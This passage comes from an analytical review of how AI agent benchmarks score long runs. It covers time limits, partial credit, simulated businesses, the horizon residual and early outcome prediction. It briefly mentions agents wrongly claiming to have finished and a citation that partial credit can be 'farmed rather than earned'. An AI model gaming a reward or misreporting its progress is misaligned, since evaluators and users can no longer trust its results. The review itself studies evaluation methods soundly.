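
The time limit cut off 518 of the 782 runs, or about two thirds. Li and colleagues describe these as 79% of 660 runs that did not pass, but only 50 runs passed, which leaves 732. If the 72 runs missing from their count also ran out of time, the share of all runs cut off would be 75%. The average run time of 88.9 minutes is misleadingly close to the limit because it includes one model, Hy3, with a listed time of 176.1 minutes, almost twice the limit. The other 16 models averaged 83.4 minutes.

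Most of these runs were not about to succeed. Depending on the model, their average reward was only 0.10 to 0.35 when time ran out. In another 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own before the time limit without passing.

The second version, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests 15 models on 77 tasks with a three-hour limit and records the reward every 30 minutes. Of the runs that passed, 42% did so after the first hour and 21% after the second, so between 21% and 42% of them would have failed under the old 90-minute limit.

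GPT-5.6 Sol passed 7 of 46 tasks in the first version and 14 of 47 similar tasks in the second, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of extra time. Between versions, the researchers also repaired faulty tasks and stopped agents from ending a run early by mistake. The software now checks an agent's claim that it has finished and sends it back to work if the claim is wrong.

### What the 30-minute reading missed

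Li and colleagues compare the 30-minute reward with the final reward in 693 runs. The mean rose from 0.29 to 0.43, so runs had earned two thirds of the eventual mean reward after a sixth of the time. Most of the increase came from the 267 runs that gained more than 0.05. If the other runs had not changed, those 267 would have gained about 0.36 each on average. Sixty runs reached the pass threshold only after the 30-minute reading. After an hour, 181 runs still gained more than 0.05, and 38 had yet to reach the pass threshold but later did.

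In 65 other runs, the final reward was more than 0.05 below the reading at 30 or 60 minutes. These runs were concentrated in games and puzzles, where a bad move can destroy earlier progress. Li and colleagues do not say how many runs they checked for such declines, so the rate is unknown.

They also do not explain why the main comparison covers only 693 of the 1,145 scored runs. Some runs may have no 30-minute reading. If the missing runs include many quick successes, the figures exaggerate how much typically changes after 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra alone solved 27 tasks within 30 minutes.

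The study plots each run's early reward against its final reward but gives no rank correlation, and one can't be calculated from the counts above. If the 267 runs that improved were already ahead at 30 minutes, the order would hardly have changed, but if they were behind, many of them would have overtaken other runs.

For models, the published ranks do set a limit. By number of tasks passed, a one-hour evaluation would have placed Hunyuan hy4 ninth instead of fourth and DeepSeek V4 Pro 13th instead of eighth. If the other 13 models kept their order relative to each other, the squared rank differences add up to 64, and

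ρ = 1 - (6 × 64)/(15 × 224) = 0.89.

Ignoring ties, 0.89 is the highest value possible, because any further changes would lower it. At least 10 of the 105 pairs of models switched order. That is good agreement overall, but an evaluator who used the one-hour results to pick the best five models would have left out hy4.

For many runs, the three-hour reward is an interim signal. In 800 runs, the agent used all three hours and failed, and among unsuccessful runs every model's mean reward was higher at the end than after one hour. A correlation between the one-hour and three-hour results would therefore partly compare one interim signal with another, which is also the limitation of the correlation between citations after 12 and 17 months.

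### Slow models and expensive hours

Hy4's successes come late mostly because its steps are slow. It needs a median of 58 steps to solve a task, fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 68. But each step takes 141 seconds on average, so hy4 can take only about 25 steps in an hour. MiniMax M3, the fastest model per step, averages 23 seconds. Hy4's median time to a solution was 121 minutes. If it ran at about 42 seconds per step, the speed of GPT-6 Astra's successes on one group of tasks, 58 steps would take 41 minutes.

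Some of the waiting may be useful reasoning and some may be slow servers, and step times do not separate the two. A buyer who needs results within an hour should count both against the model, but a researcher who wants to know what the model can do should not count slow servers. The move to longer limits helps Hy4, a model from Tencent, where several of the benchmark's designers also work.

A limit on steps would favour other models. GPT-6 Astra solves 22 tasks within 50 steps, GPT-5.6 Sol solves 14, and no other model solves more than 10. MiniMax M3, which takes a median of 218 steps on the tasks it solves, would lose most of its successes.

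More time can also change the ranking of the top models. On the 47 tasks of the older type, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both had a mean reward of 0.53 after an hour. After three hours, Astra had 0.56 and Sol had 0.58. The difference is small and could be due to chance, since each model tried each task only once. On all 77 tasks, Astra stayed ahead throughout, though Sol closed most of the gap.

These comparisons read the one-hour results from runs that had three hours, and agents told to finish within one hour might have ranked differently.

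A spending limit would cut the most from the end of a run, because each step resends the growing record of earlier steps and the provider charges for it again. The second-hour cost per pass in the table is an estimate from the published shares.

| Hour | Share of spending | Share of passes | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 18% | 58% | $90 |
| Second | 31% | 21% | about $430 |
| Third | 51% | 21% | $708 |

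Stopping runs after two hours would have halved the cost and lost a fifth of the passes. The true saving is probably smaller, because the estimates leave out providers' discounts for repeated text. Costs differ even more between models. Running the full benchmark once costs about $285 with hy4 and $30,581 with GPT-6 Astra, or $19 and $838 per solved task. A limit of a few dollars per task would stop Astra long before it reached most of its solutions but would barely affect the average hy4 run.

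### Human experts overtake agents

The best-known example of a ranking that changes with the time allowed comes from RE-Bench, which compares people with AI on seven open-ended tasks in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published it in 2024 (Wijk, Lin and colleagues). In the study, 61 human experts made 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks.

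With two hours per task, the best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, so this last result is better evidence about the value of trying again than about long, continuous work. An evaluator who stopped after two hours would still have been wrong about who does better with eight.

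The agents in that study are two years old, and the crossing point has probably moved. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* cannot show where it is now, because no people took part. It does show that the agents of 2026 still make progress in their second and third hours, so the idea that agents only do well in short bursts is out of date. METR's later measure, the time horizon, does not locate the crossing point either. Li and colleagues describe it as an estimate of how long people need for the tasks that an agent completes at a fixed success rate. It does not measure how much the same agent would gain from another eight hours.

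### Simulated companies

When the limit is in simulated days, slow servers don't affect the result, because the simulated clock pauses while the agent thinks, but investment matters more. Three benchmarks put an agent in charge of a business and grade it on how much money it has at the end.

| | CEO-Bench | YC-Bench | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 500 days | one year | one year |
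| Starting money | $1 million | $200,000 | $500 |
| Run ends early if | cash falls below zero | funds fall below zero | the $2 daily fee goes unpaid for over 10 days in a row |
| Main score | best of three runs | average of three runs | average of five runs |

At the software company in CEO-Bench, described earlier, customers decide at each monthly billing date whether to stay, so cutting quality saves money immediately but reduces revenue later. In Claude Fable 5's best run, the agent paid for advertising, development and capacity, and its balance fell from $1 million to about $626,000 by day 30. It ended with $12.63 million. If the benchmark had stopped on day 30, this run would have ranked below one in which the agent had spent almost nothing.

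The most successful strategy in the study also lost money at first. Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program with fixed prices and spending rules, without a language model, and tried 24 versions of it. The best version ended with $15.76 million, more than any AI agent. It used the highest of three spending levels, with $6,200 a day for development from the start, and did not advertise until day 20. By then it had spent about $120,000 on development alone.

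Early readings also miss most of the failures. Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each, and 25 of the 48 runs went bankrupt. They report the longest, average and standard deviation of survival time for each model, which with only three runs is enough to work out when each bankruptcy happened.

| Checkpoint | Already bankrupt | Still in business | Bankrupt later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 125 | 6 | 42 | 19 |
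| Day 250 | 18 | 30 | 7 |

A grader who stopped a quarter of the way through would have counted 42 companies as survivors, but almost half of them later failed. Of the companies still surviving halfway through, nearly one in four later failed. Even the strongest models had late failures. One run of Claude Fable 5 went bankrupt on day 385, and two runs of GPT-5.5 did so on days 267 and 436.

The number of customers is an unreliable proxy for cash. Claude Opus 4.8 had no customers left by the middle of its best run, yet it finished with $2.4 million, third among the models. It had built a large customer base early and then stopped investing in it.

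GPT-5.6 Sol also let its customer base shrink, had no customers left by day 420, and finished second with $11.31 million. Claude Fable 5 still had paying customers in the final week. The score counts only cash, so having customers left at the end added nothing to it. Running the benchmark for another 200 days would probably have widened the gap between the two.

Chen and colleagues also tested a 50-day version and told the agents about the shorter period. No model finished above $1 million. This does not show how the 500-day runs were doing on day 50, because agents had more reason to invest when they had 500 days.

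### How bankruptcies enter the score

A company that goes bankrupt in CEO-Bench scores zero, however fast it was losing money. Because the main score is the best of three runs, a bankruptcy may not affect the ranking. GPT-5.6 Sol came second although two of its three runs went bankrupt, on about days 187 and 195. If the main score were the median run, Sol would score zero and rank behind Qwen 3.7 Max, which completed all three runs but never made more than $365,000.

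Taking the best run rewards risk. Suppose a strategy ends with $10 million one time in three and goes bankrupt otherwise. The best of three runs will show $10 million in 70% of evaluations, but a company's owner would want to know that the strategy usually goes bankrupt. All the runs also used the same random seed, so they show only how agents cope with one simulated market.

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) averages over three runs instead. The agent manages eight employees who carry out contracts for six clients. Some clients secretly add work after the agent accepts a contract, which makes the deadline almost impossible to meet. Others reward loyalty, and after several successful contracts their work can take as little as half the effort.

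Of 36 runs, 14 went bankrupt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three runs and ended with an average of $103,000, about half its starting money. If the bankrupt runs ended near zero, the third must have ended with around $310,000. Sonnet would count as profitable under CEO-Bench's best-run rule, but as a failure if judged by its average.

Vending-Bench 2 lets readers of its leaderboard choose between the ordinary arithmetic mean and the geometric mean, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. One very bad run lowers the geometric mean much more. If four runs end with $10,000 and one with $10, the arithmetic mean is $8,002 and the geometric mean is about $2,500. Both are valid, but the geometric mean is more useful to a reader who cares about reliability.

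### When an early balance is informative

In YC-Bench, the models' average balances began to separate about 60 days into the year, which He and colleagues attribute to the loyalty effect. Models that concentrated on one or two clients soon had less work per contract, so they completed more contracts and gained still more trust. Models that spread their work among many clients never got this reduction in work, while their payroll kept rising. This compounding enlarges early leads, so a grader who stopped after three months would probably have recognised the leading group of Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, which all averaged over $1 million at the end.

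The early balance would be less useful for single runs. In one of three runs, nine of Claude Opus 4.6's contracts failed in the second half of the year for reasons other than client dishonesty, and it finished with $750,000, well below its average of $1.27 million. A curve that averages three runs also doesn't show when one run overtakes another.

Three months is too early to see most bankruptcies. At the midpoints of the published salary ranges, payroll is roughly $46,000 a month. An agent that earned nothing could cover four months and would fail in the fifth, so it would still be solvent at the quarter mark but bankrupt by the halfway mark. One Grok 4.20 bankruptcy fits this pattern. The agent accepted a contract in March, neither finished nor cancelled it, and ran out of money 81 days later.

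Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an agent a vending machine in San Francisco. The agent finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. On the September 2026 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182.

Money comes in sooner in Vending-Bench 2 than in CEO-Bench, since the agent can sell a delivery within days and use the proceeds to buy the next one. Chen and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5 in both benchmarks. Its average balance in Vending-Bench 2 rose fairly steadily to about $5,700 after some early ups and downs, while its best run in CEO-Bench had large losses and recoveries well into the middle of the run. Judging from these curves, a balance after three or six months probably predicts the final result better for the vending machine than for the software company, but neither benchmark reports a rank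 correlation for any checkpoint.

Even with a vending machine, a very early reading can favour the wrong agent. An idle agent that only paid the $2 daily fee would have $318 after three months. One that had just spent $300 of its $500 on stock would have less cash but would own goods to sell. The idle agent would run out of money on day 250. Andon Labs tells the agents that unrealised profits do not count, which is fair at the end of the year because they can sell their stock in time. A grader who stopped them without warning would penalise any agent that had just restocked.

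Good results in Vending-Bench 2, where returns are quick, do not guarantee good results in CEO-Bench, where they are slow. Claude Opus 4.7 increased its money about 22-fold in Vending-Bench 2. In CEO-Bench, its best run lost 93% of the starting cash, after the agent had repeatedly cut spending and waited. The benchmarks differ in many other ways, but one would expect this result from an agent that protects its current balance.

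### Crops and readings during the season

Even an informative early reading helps an agent only if the agent can still change something. *SlowLab* (2026) tests agents on slow crop experiments over a simulated year. Starting an experiment commits part of the facility where the crops grow, and the agent cannot free that part without a loss. In one condition, the agent can read every measurement while the crops grow, and in the other it sees only the totals for each finished crop.

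Three low-cost language models worked on 48 sites they had not seen before, and measurements during the season never changed what they planted. The models grew two batches, planting each all at once and starting the second after harvesting the first. When the first readings arrived, there was no free space to try something else, and by the next planting the models already had the final totals. Staggered plantings would have let them use readings from one crop to choose the next.

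The models ended 3.99 to 5.60 euros per square metre below a baseline program that uses no language model. Better use of the readings might not have closed that gap, since the baseline did not benefit from them either. *SlowLab* attributes the problem to how the agents start and explore, because they interpreted the final evidence well enough. The result is little evidence of whether the same readings would help an outside evaluator, who only has to predict the harvest and does not need free space to act on the prediction.

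## What partial credit says about finishing the task

Most runs in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench did not finish the task, but many completed part of it. Partial credit helps an evaluator compare agents that rarely finish. It is weaker evidence that an agent is close to finishing, because agents with similar credit can fail in quite different ways.

### From sub-goals to a score

Li and colleagues split each task into sub-goals, score each one from 0 to 1, and take the weighted average:

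R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k,

where r_k is the score on sub-goal k and w_k is its weight. The weights are equal unless the designers want the final goal to count for more. Some sub-goals are all-or-nothing, such as passing a set of tests. Others measure how close the agent came, so a reproduced result earns full credit within a tolerance and less as the error grows. A third kind covers repeated attempts, such as the share of a game's levels that the agent wins.

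*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) uses a similar score. In its example, a program sends its database too many queries, and an agent earns 0.25 for finding the cause, 0.35 for reducing the number of queries, 0.20 for keeping the data intact and 0.20 for passing the tests. An agent that does everything except pass the tests earns 0.80, although few teams would accept its fix.

A run passes a task in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench if its reward is at least 0.95, so it can pass without finishing everything. Only about half of the 50 passes in the first version had a perfect score. That version awards credit only at the end of a run, so only the second version's half-hourly readings are interim signals.

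### When few agents finish

If only perfect scores counted, 10 of the 17 models in the first version would tie at zero, but partial credit separates them. Of the 782 runs, 241 scored less than 0.05 and 491 scored higher without passing. An all-or-nothing score would give both groups zero. Kimi K2.6 passed no task, but its best run scored 0.94 and four others scored at least 0.75.

The second version has 30 tasks. In each, the agent sees examples of what a scientific or engineering program does and must write a program that behaves the same way in new cases. Li and colleagues report an average score of 0.22 on these tasks with all-or-nothing scoring and 0.65 with partial credit. If successful runs earned full credit, the unsuccessful ones averaged about 0.55 under partial credit.

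It is harder to say whether partial credit identifies the models that finish more tasks. In the first version, mean reward and pass rate had a rank correlation of 0.74, but some of this agreement is automatic because passed tasks count towards the mean reward. Grok 4.5 passed 13 of 46 tasks, and those passes supplied more than half of its mean reward of 0.51. It averaged about 0.33 on the other 33 tasks. GLM 5.2 passed one task and averaged about 0.30 on the other 45. The best model therefore earned only slightly more credit on unfinished tasks than a model that almost never finished. The gap might have been larger on the same set of tasks, since the ones Grok didn't pass were probably harder.

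### Ten stages in a row

Suppose a task has ten equally weighted stages, and an agent can attempt each stage only after passing the one before. If it passes each stage with probability p, then

mean credit = (p + p² + … + p¹⁰) / 10, and completion rate = p¹⁰.

| Success rate per stage | Mean credit | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 95% | 0.76 | 0.60 |
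| 99% | 0.95 | 0.90 |

If a task's ten stages did not depend on each other, an agent with a 90% chance of passing each stage would have a mean credit of 0.90 but complete only 35% of tasks. An evaluator therefore can't convert credit into a completion rate without knowing how the stages depend on each other.

In the table, the agent with more credit also finishes more often, but this need not hold when agents fail at different stages. Suppose one agent always passes the first nine of ten stages and passes the last one 10% of the time. Another passes all ten half the time and otherwise passes none. The second agent finishes five times as often as the first, but its mean credit is only 0.50, compared with 0.91 for the first.

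These two agents are the extreme cases. An unfinished run can earn at most 0.9, so if the mean credit is m, the completion rate must lie between 10m - 9 (or zero, if that is negative) and m. A mean credit of 0.91 is compatible with any completion rate from 10% to 91%, and 0.50 with any rate from zero to 50%. Giving the last stage more weight helps, but that stage would need over 56% of the total weight before the second agent scored higher.

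The first agent may still be the better choice for someone who can do the last stage by hand. Someone who can only rerun the task and check the result will get a success within two attempts 75% of the time with the second agent and 19% with the first.

Some real runs resemble those of the first agent. Li and colleagues found 14 runs in which an agent stopped early with a reward of at least 0.75 but below the pass threshold. Seven of these, by seven different models, were on the same legal task, with rewards between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes left. Li and colleagues expect improvement to appear in near-misses before it appears in pass rates, and this may be true across many tasks. But when seven models stop at about the same reward, the missing part is probably much harder than its share of the reward suggests. Khanal and colleagues order their sub-goals from simplest to hardest, so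 the last 20% of the credit in their tasks may represent far more than 20% of the difficulty.

A constant success rate is also a simplification. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Such a decline raises partial credit for the same completion rate. An agent that succeeds at 95% on each of the first five stages and 85% on each of the next five completes 34% of tasks, almost the same as with 90% throughout, but its mean credit is 0.67 instead of 0.59.

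Partial credit used as a training reward can also be "farmed rather than earned" (*T1*, 2026), meaning that an agent may learn to collect it without finishing the task.

### Comparing a long task with its parts

An agent that completes 35% of ten-stage tasks may have no particular difficulty with long work, because a 90% success rate per stage would produce the same result. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to check:

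1. Divide the task into stages that can each be verified.
2. Start the agent at each stage with the earlier ones correctly completed, and measure its success rate, q.
3. Multiply these rates to predict how often the agent should complete the whole task.
4. Compare the prediction with the success rate in unbroken runs.

They call the difference the *horizon residual*:

Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed), where P_expected = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_n.

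If an agent passes the first of two stages 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time, its predicted completion rate is 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. If it completes 30% of unbroken runs, Γ = ln(0.72/0.30) = 0.88. Γ is zero when the actual completion rate matches the prediction, and negative when the agent completes more unbroken runs than predicted.

The residual Γ can also be split by stage. It is the sum of ln(q_i/r_i), where r_i is the success rate at stage i in unbroken runs that have passed every earlier stage. The largest term shows where the shortfall appears, but the cause may be earlier. For example, an edit in stage one may break something in stage three.

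An evaluator needs many full runs to measure Γ well. In an example from Peng and colleagues, each of four repairs succeeds 80% of the time, so the predicted success rate for a full run is 41%, but the observed rate is 10%. This gives Γ = 1.41. With 50 trials of each repair and 50 full runs, their approximate formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 2.3, so the predicted rate could be anywhere from 1.7 to 10 times the true rate. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the full runs, because only about five of them succeed.

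The paper has no experiments of its own. Its most striking example comes from SWE-Milestone, which has 98 milestones in seven software projects. Agents score about 80% or more when they start each milestone from a correct version of the code, but the best score is 38.03% when they work continuously and build on their own code.

Ordinary compounding could explain this result even if long work does not make agents worse. Projects average 14 milestones. If the score were the share of milestones passed, an 80% success rate per milestone would give a score of 27% when each milestone depends on passing all the earlier ones, and 80% when they are independent. The observed 38% lies between the two, so any effect left after compounding could be positive, zero or negative, depending on how the milestones depend on each other. One agent's fall from 93.2% to 21.1% on the scikit-learn project is harder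 to explain this way, because compounding alone would produce it only in a chain of more than 60 milestones.

ChainSWE makes a more direct comparison, using 304 bugs arranged in 100 sequences. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when all earlier code was correct, and 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. They failed 663 times on bugs after the first in a sequence, and in 318 of those cases the same system had fixed the same bug when it started from correct code. Inherited mistakes may explain up to about half of the 663 failures, though some agents would have failed a second attempt by chance even with correct code.

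The prediction is also easy to get wrong. A clean start can show the agent where one stage ends and the next begins, which it would have to work out in an unbroken run, and may come with a larger total budget. The evaluator must also multiply success rates within each task before averaging over tasks. Khanal and colleagues cite a result from another benchmark, τ-bench, in which GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and in all eight of eight attempts 25% of the time. Raising the 61% average to the eighth power would predict only 2%, because that calculation ignores that some tasks are easy every time.

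### Scores for the path of a research agent

A clean start can also be a disadvantage, because an agent learns from its earlier attempts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Final Scores*, a study of seven models on 36 research and engineering tasks. Near the middle of each run, they let one copy of the agent continue normally and gave another the same unfinished solution without any memory or notes. For six of the seven models, the next version scored an average of 0.04 to 0.15 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the agent kept its memory. The seventh, Kimi K2.7 Code, did slightly worse with its memory.

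In these tasks, an agent improves a working but deliberately poor program or model for two to twelve hours, saving a new version after each change. *Beyond Final Scores* rates the path in three ways:

- *Solution framing* measures how soon the agent finds a good solution. It averages the best score so far over versions 1 to 5, 6 to 10 and 11 to 20, and gives each period a third of the weight.
- *Execution* measures how often a new version works. A working version loses up to half its credit if the agent needed several failed builds to produce it.
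- *Feedback control* measures how much of its best score the agent keeps to the end, and how fully and quickly it recovers after a change that makes things worse.

Solution framing follows the final result partly because the best score so far often becomes the final score. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first on both, and LongCat-2.0 ranks sixth on both. Execution scores range only from 0.88 to 0.97, so they separate the models less. A model can score high on feedback control and still have a weaker final result. LongCat-2.0 has the highest feedback control score, 0.928, partly because it saved only about five versions per run and had few setbacks to recover from.

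The underlying data allow a simpler test of how early scores relate to final ones. The first column below is approximate because it multiplies each model's average best score by the average share of that score already present in its first version.

| Model | First version | Best version | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
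| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| LongCat-2.0 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

The score of an agent's first saved version has a rank correlation of only about 0.07 with its final result. Four of the early scores are too close to order reliably, but even the most favourable order would raise the correlation only to 0.36. Gemini looks best at first partly because it saves few versions, about 2.5 per run, so its first one contains more of its work. Comparing agents after a fixed number of hours might show a stronger relation.

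The score of an agent's best version has a rank correlation of 0.86 with its final result. The main exception is DeepSeek, which found better solutions than Kimi or LongCat but kept only 80% of its best score. If every agent had submitted its best version, DeepSeek would have moved from last place to fifth. In a case like this, a good interim score reflects real progress that the agent later loses, and restoring the best version before the end would recover much of it.

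### Rankings on short and long tasks

Evaluators could avoid long runs if short tasks ranked agents in the same order as long tasks do. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take a person anywhere from less than five minutes to more than two hours. Each model tried each task three times. Average completion fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest.

The ranking changed less than the paper suggests. The paper gives completion rates in two tables whose figures differ slightly, and the rank correlation between the shortest and longest tasks is about 0.80 in one and 0.92 in the other. GLM-4.5 Air falls from first place to fourth only in the first table, though the paper treats this as a main finding. In the second, it is fourth on both sets of tasks. The top four models were within about four percentage points of each other on short tasks in both tables,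 so their order on those tasks means little.

Other reversals are large enough to matter. Qwen3 30B completed 76% of the short tasks and Mistral Small 3.2 completed 74%, but on the longest tasks Qwen3 30B completed only 34%, compared with 56% for Mistral Small 3.2. A buyer could not have predicted this gap from the short-task results.

Partial credit did not provide that warning either. Partial credit on the shortest tasks had a rank correlation of 0.90 with completion of the longest tasks. In the same table, completion of the shortest tasks had a correlation of 0.92 with completion of the longest, a negligible difference with ten models.

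On the longest tasks, credit and completion ranked the models almost identically (0.99), and average credit was only 0.06 higher than average completion. Many runs either finished or failed immediately. GLM-4.5 Air completed 69% of its runs, and another 25% ended before reaching the first sub-goal, which left about 6% in between. Partial credit therefore added little in that study. It adds a lot in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where few runs finish, but it agrees less well with completion there.

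The time a task takes a person is also a rough measure of its length for an agent. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks that take a person as long need 15 to 25. Average credit fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

Khanal and colleagues argue that success falls faster than compounding predicts. They treat a long task (30 to 120 minutes) as four short ones, which predicts that Qwen3 30B would complete 0.758⁴ = 33% of long tasks, but it completed 22%. However, eight of the ten models did better than the same calculation predicts. DeepSeek V3, for example, completed 85% against a predicted 74%. The comparison depends mostly on the assumption that a long task equals four short ones, which is a good reason to measure the stages directly,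 as the horizon residual requires.

Their advice to split long tasks into short ones has a similar problem. They estimate that splitting could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on a single short task. But if a long task has three such parts and all must succeed, the expected rate is 0.929³ = 80%, which is no improvement. Splitting helps more when someone checks each part and repeats the ones that fail.

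### Tests of simpler skills

Another approach is to test skills that long tasks seem to require. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues designed simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025), and compared agents' results with their scores on SWE-bench. One adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three other tests correlated above 0.8. A test of only about ten steps correlated strongly with many other tests that take hundreds of steps.

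If results like these hold up, a developer could get a rough estimate of a new agent's ability at very little cost. But with ten agents, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.95 would be 0.80 to 0.99, and with five it would be 0.42 to almost 1. Choosing the best of several tests also tends to exaggerate its correlation. Brown and colleagues describe their predictions of SWE-bench scores as correct but with large error bars.

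The correlation also does not establish that adaptability is a precursor of success on long tasks. Stronger models tend to do better on most tests, so almost any moderately difficult test would correlate with SWE-bench across a wide range of models. A stricter check would compare models with similar scores on ordinary short tasks and see whether the more adaptable ones finish more long tasks. Even if they did, the adaptability test would help evaluators choose between agents but could not predict which of one agent's runs will succeed.

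## Predicting the result of an unfinished run

An evaluator who stops a run early can either grade the work done so far or predict how the run would have ended and record that prediction as the result. EarlyEval, the program by Shi and colleagues, takes the second approach. It estimates the chances of success and failure after every step and stops the run when either chance is high enough.

In one reported run, an agent fixed a bug in a Python library by changing a single line at step 23. It spent another 22 steps on testing without changing the source code again, and the fix passed. Stopping at step 23 would have given the same result in about half the steps.

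### How EarlyEval works

1. Shi and colleagues collected about 21,700 finished runs on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, TerminalBench and Toolathlon, which has 108 tasks that require many different tools. They cut each run into partial runs, one ending at each step, and labelled all of them with the run's final result. Long runs have more partial runs, so each of those counts for less.
2. They described each partial run with up to 517 numbers. Of these, 115 record behaviour, such as how many edits the agent has made and whether it is repeating itself. Another 320 summarise the text of the task, the agent's actions and the responses to them. The other 82 compare the agent's work with a correct solution, which only SWE-bench Verified provides.
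3. They trained two classifiers on these numbers, one to predict success and one to predict failure. Each combines many small decision trees and takes less than a millisecond per step.
4. They calibrated the results, so that about 90% of the partial runs with an estimated 90% chance of success do succeed.
5. They set a threshold for each classifier. The run stops at the first step where either probability reaches its threshold, and otherwise continues to its natural end.

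The calibration method is Platt scaling,

p = σ(a × logit(s) + b),

where s is the classifier's raw score, logit(s) = ln(s/(1 - s)), and σ converts the result back into a probability. The constants a and b come from training runs set aside for the purpose. If a = 0.8 and b = -0.1, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.91, and the run continues if the threshold is 0.95.

EarlyEval's two classifiers probably amount to a single forecast. Shi and colleagues use two so that evidence for success and evidence for failure can build up separately, but both learn from the same numbers with the same settings, and one predicts the exact opposite of the other. Their probabilities should therefore add up to almost 1. With both thresholds at 0.95, a run in effect continues while its estimated chance of success is between 5% and 95%.

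Shi and colleagues tested the program on unfamiliar agents by leaving one agent out of the training data, predicting its results, and repeating this for every agent. On TerminalBench, the left-out agent may share its model or surrounding software with agents still in the training data, so the researchers ran two stricter tests. One left out every run with the same model, and the other every run with the same software.

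However, the tasks are the same in training and testing, so the classifiers can learn which tasks most earlier agents failed and predict failure partly for that reason. This works for an agent of ordinary ability, but it could lead to stopping a new model's runs on the tasks where it improves on earlier models. Leaving out the task description hardly changed the results, but the agent's commands and error messages also reveal which task it is working on.

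### Savings and errors

The table gives results at the thresholds Shi and colleagues recommend. The resolve rate is the share of tasks an agent completes, and the figures in brackets are the share of all runs stopped with each prediction.

| Benchmark | Threshold | Steps saved | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting failure | Average error in resolve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
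| SWE-bench Verified | 0.95 | 26% | 94% (20%) | 97% (14%) | 1.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new model | 0.90 | 25% | 83% (2%) | 89% (19%) | 2.1 points |
| TerminalBench, new software | 0.85 | 18% | 69% (6%) | 92% (11%) | 2.0 points |
| Toolathlon | 0.90 | 23% | almost none made | 97% (28%) | 0.9 points |

The savings in input tokens are larger, ranging from 29% to 44%, because late steps use the most tokens. Lower thresholds save more but cause larger errors. On SWE-bench Verified, a threshold of 0.75 saves 63% of the steps, with an average error of 4.1 points.

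Shi and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 89% to 97%, but the figures for TerminalBench and Toolathlon count only predictions of failure. If predictions of success were included, accuracy on TerminalBench with new software would be about 84%. They also chose the thresholds after seeing the errors on these same runs, so errors on new runs may be somewhat larger.

Wrong predictions of success raise the resolve rate and wrong predictions of failure lower it, so the errors partly cancel. On SWE-bench Verified, wrong predictions of success added about 1.2 points on average, and wrong predictions of failure subtracted 0.5. If an evaluator uses only predictions of failure, every mistake lowers the resolve rate. On TerminalBench with new models, using only predictions of failure lowered it by 2 points on average.

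### Why failure is easier to predict

Predictions of success held up only on SWE-bench Verified, probably mainly because agents fail more often on the other benchmarks. About a third of the 15,889 TerminalBench runs analysed in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) succeeded, so always predicting failure would be right two thirds of the time. With that success rate, 90% confidence that a run will succeed requires evidence favouring success by about 19 to 1, while the same confidence that it will fail requires only about 4 to 1 in favour of failure.

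The published solutions for SWE-bench Verified are a less likely explanation. When Shi and colleagues removed all the numbers based on them, accuracy fell only from 95.0% to 93.9%, and the share of steps saved fell from 26.0% to 24.7%.

Failure may also be easier to spot than success. An agent that keeps repeating itself is probably stuck, but one that appears to have finished may have missed a case that the tests cover.

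Unfamiliar software hurts predictions of success more than an unfamiliar model does. Shi and colleagues suggest that the software largely sets the order in which an agent edits, tests and reads feedback, so patterns learned with other software no longer apply. With new software and a threshold of 0.97, EarlyEval predicted success in very few TerminalBench runs, and only 37% of those predictions were right. Probabilities calibrated on familiar agents may therefore be wrong for a new one.

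### Errors on particular agents

Even when the average error is one or two points, the error for one agent can be much larger. Cao applied a version of EarlyEval to 4,989 runs by ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, without using the published solutions. This version stopped 57% of the runs at a threshold of 0.95, compared with 35% in the original study, so it is not an exact replication.

| | Right | Wrong |
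|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 2,333 | 132 |
| Predicted failure | 305 | 52 |

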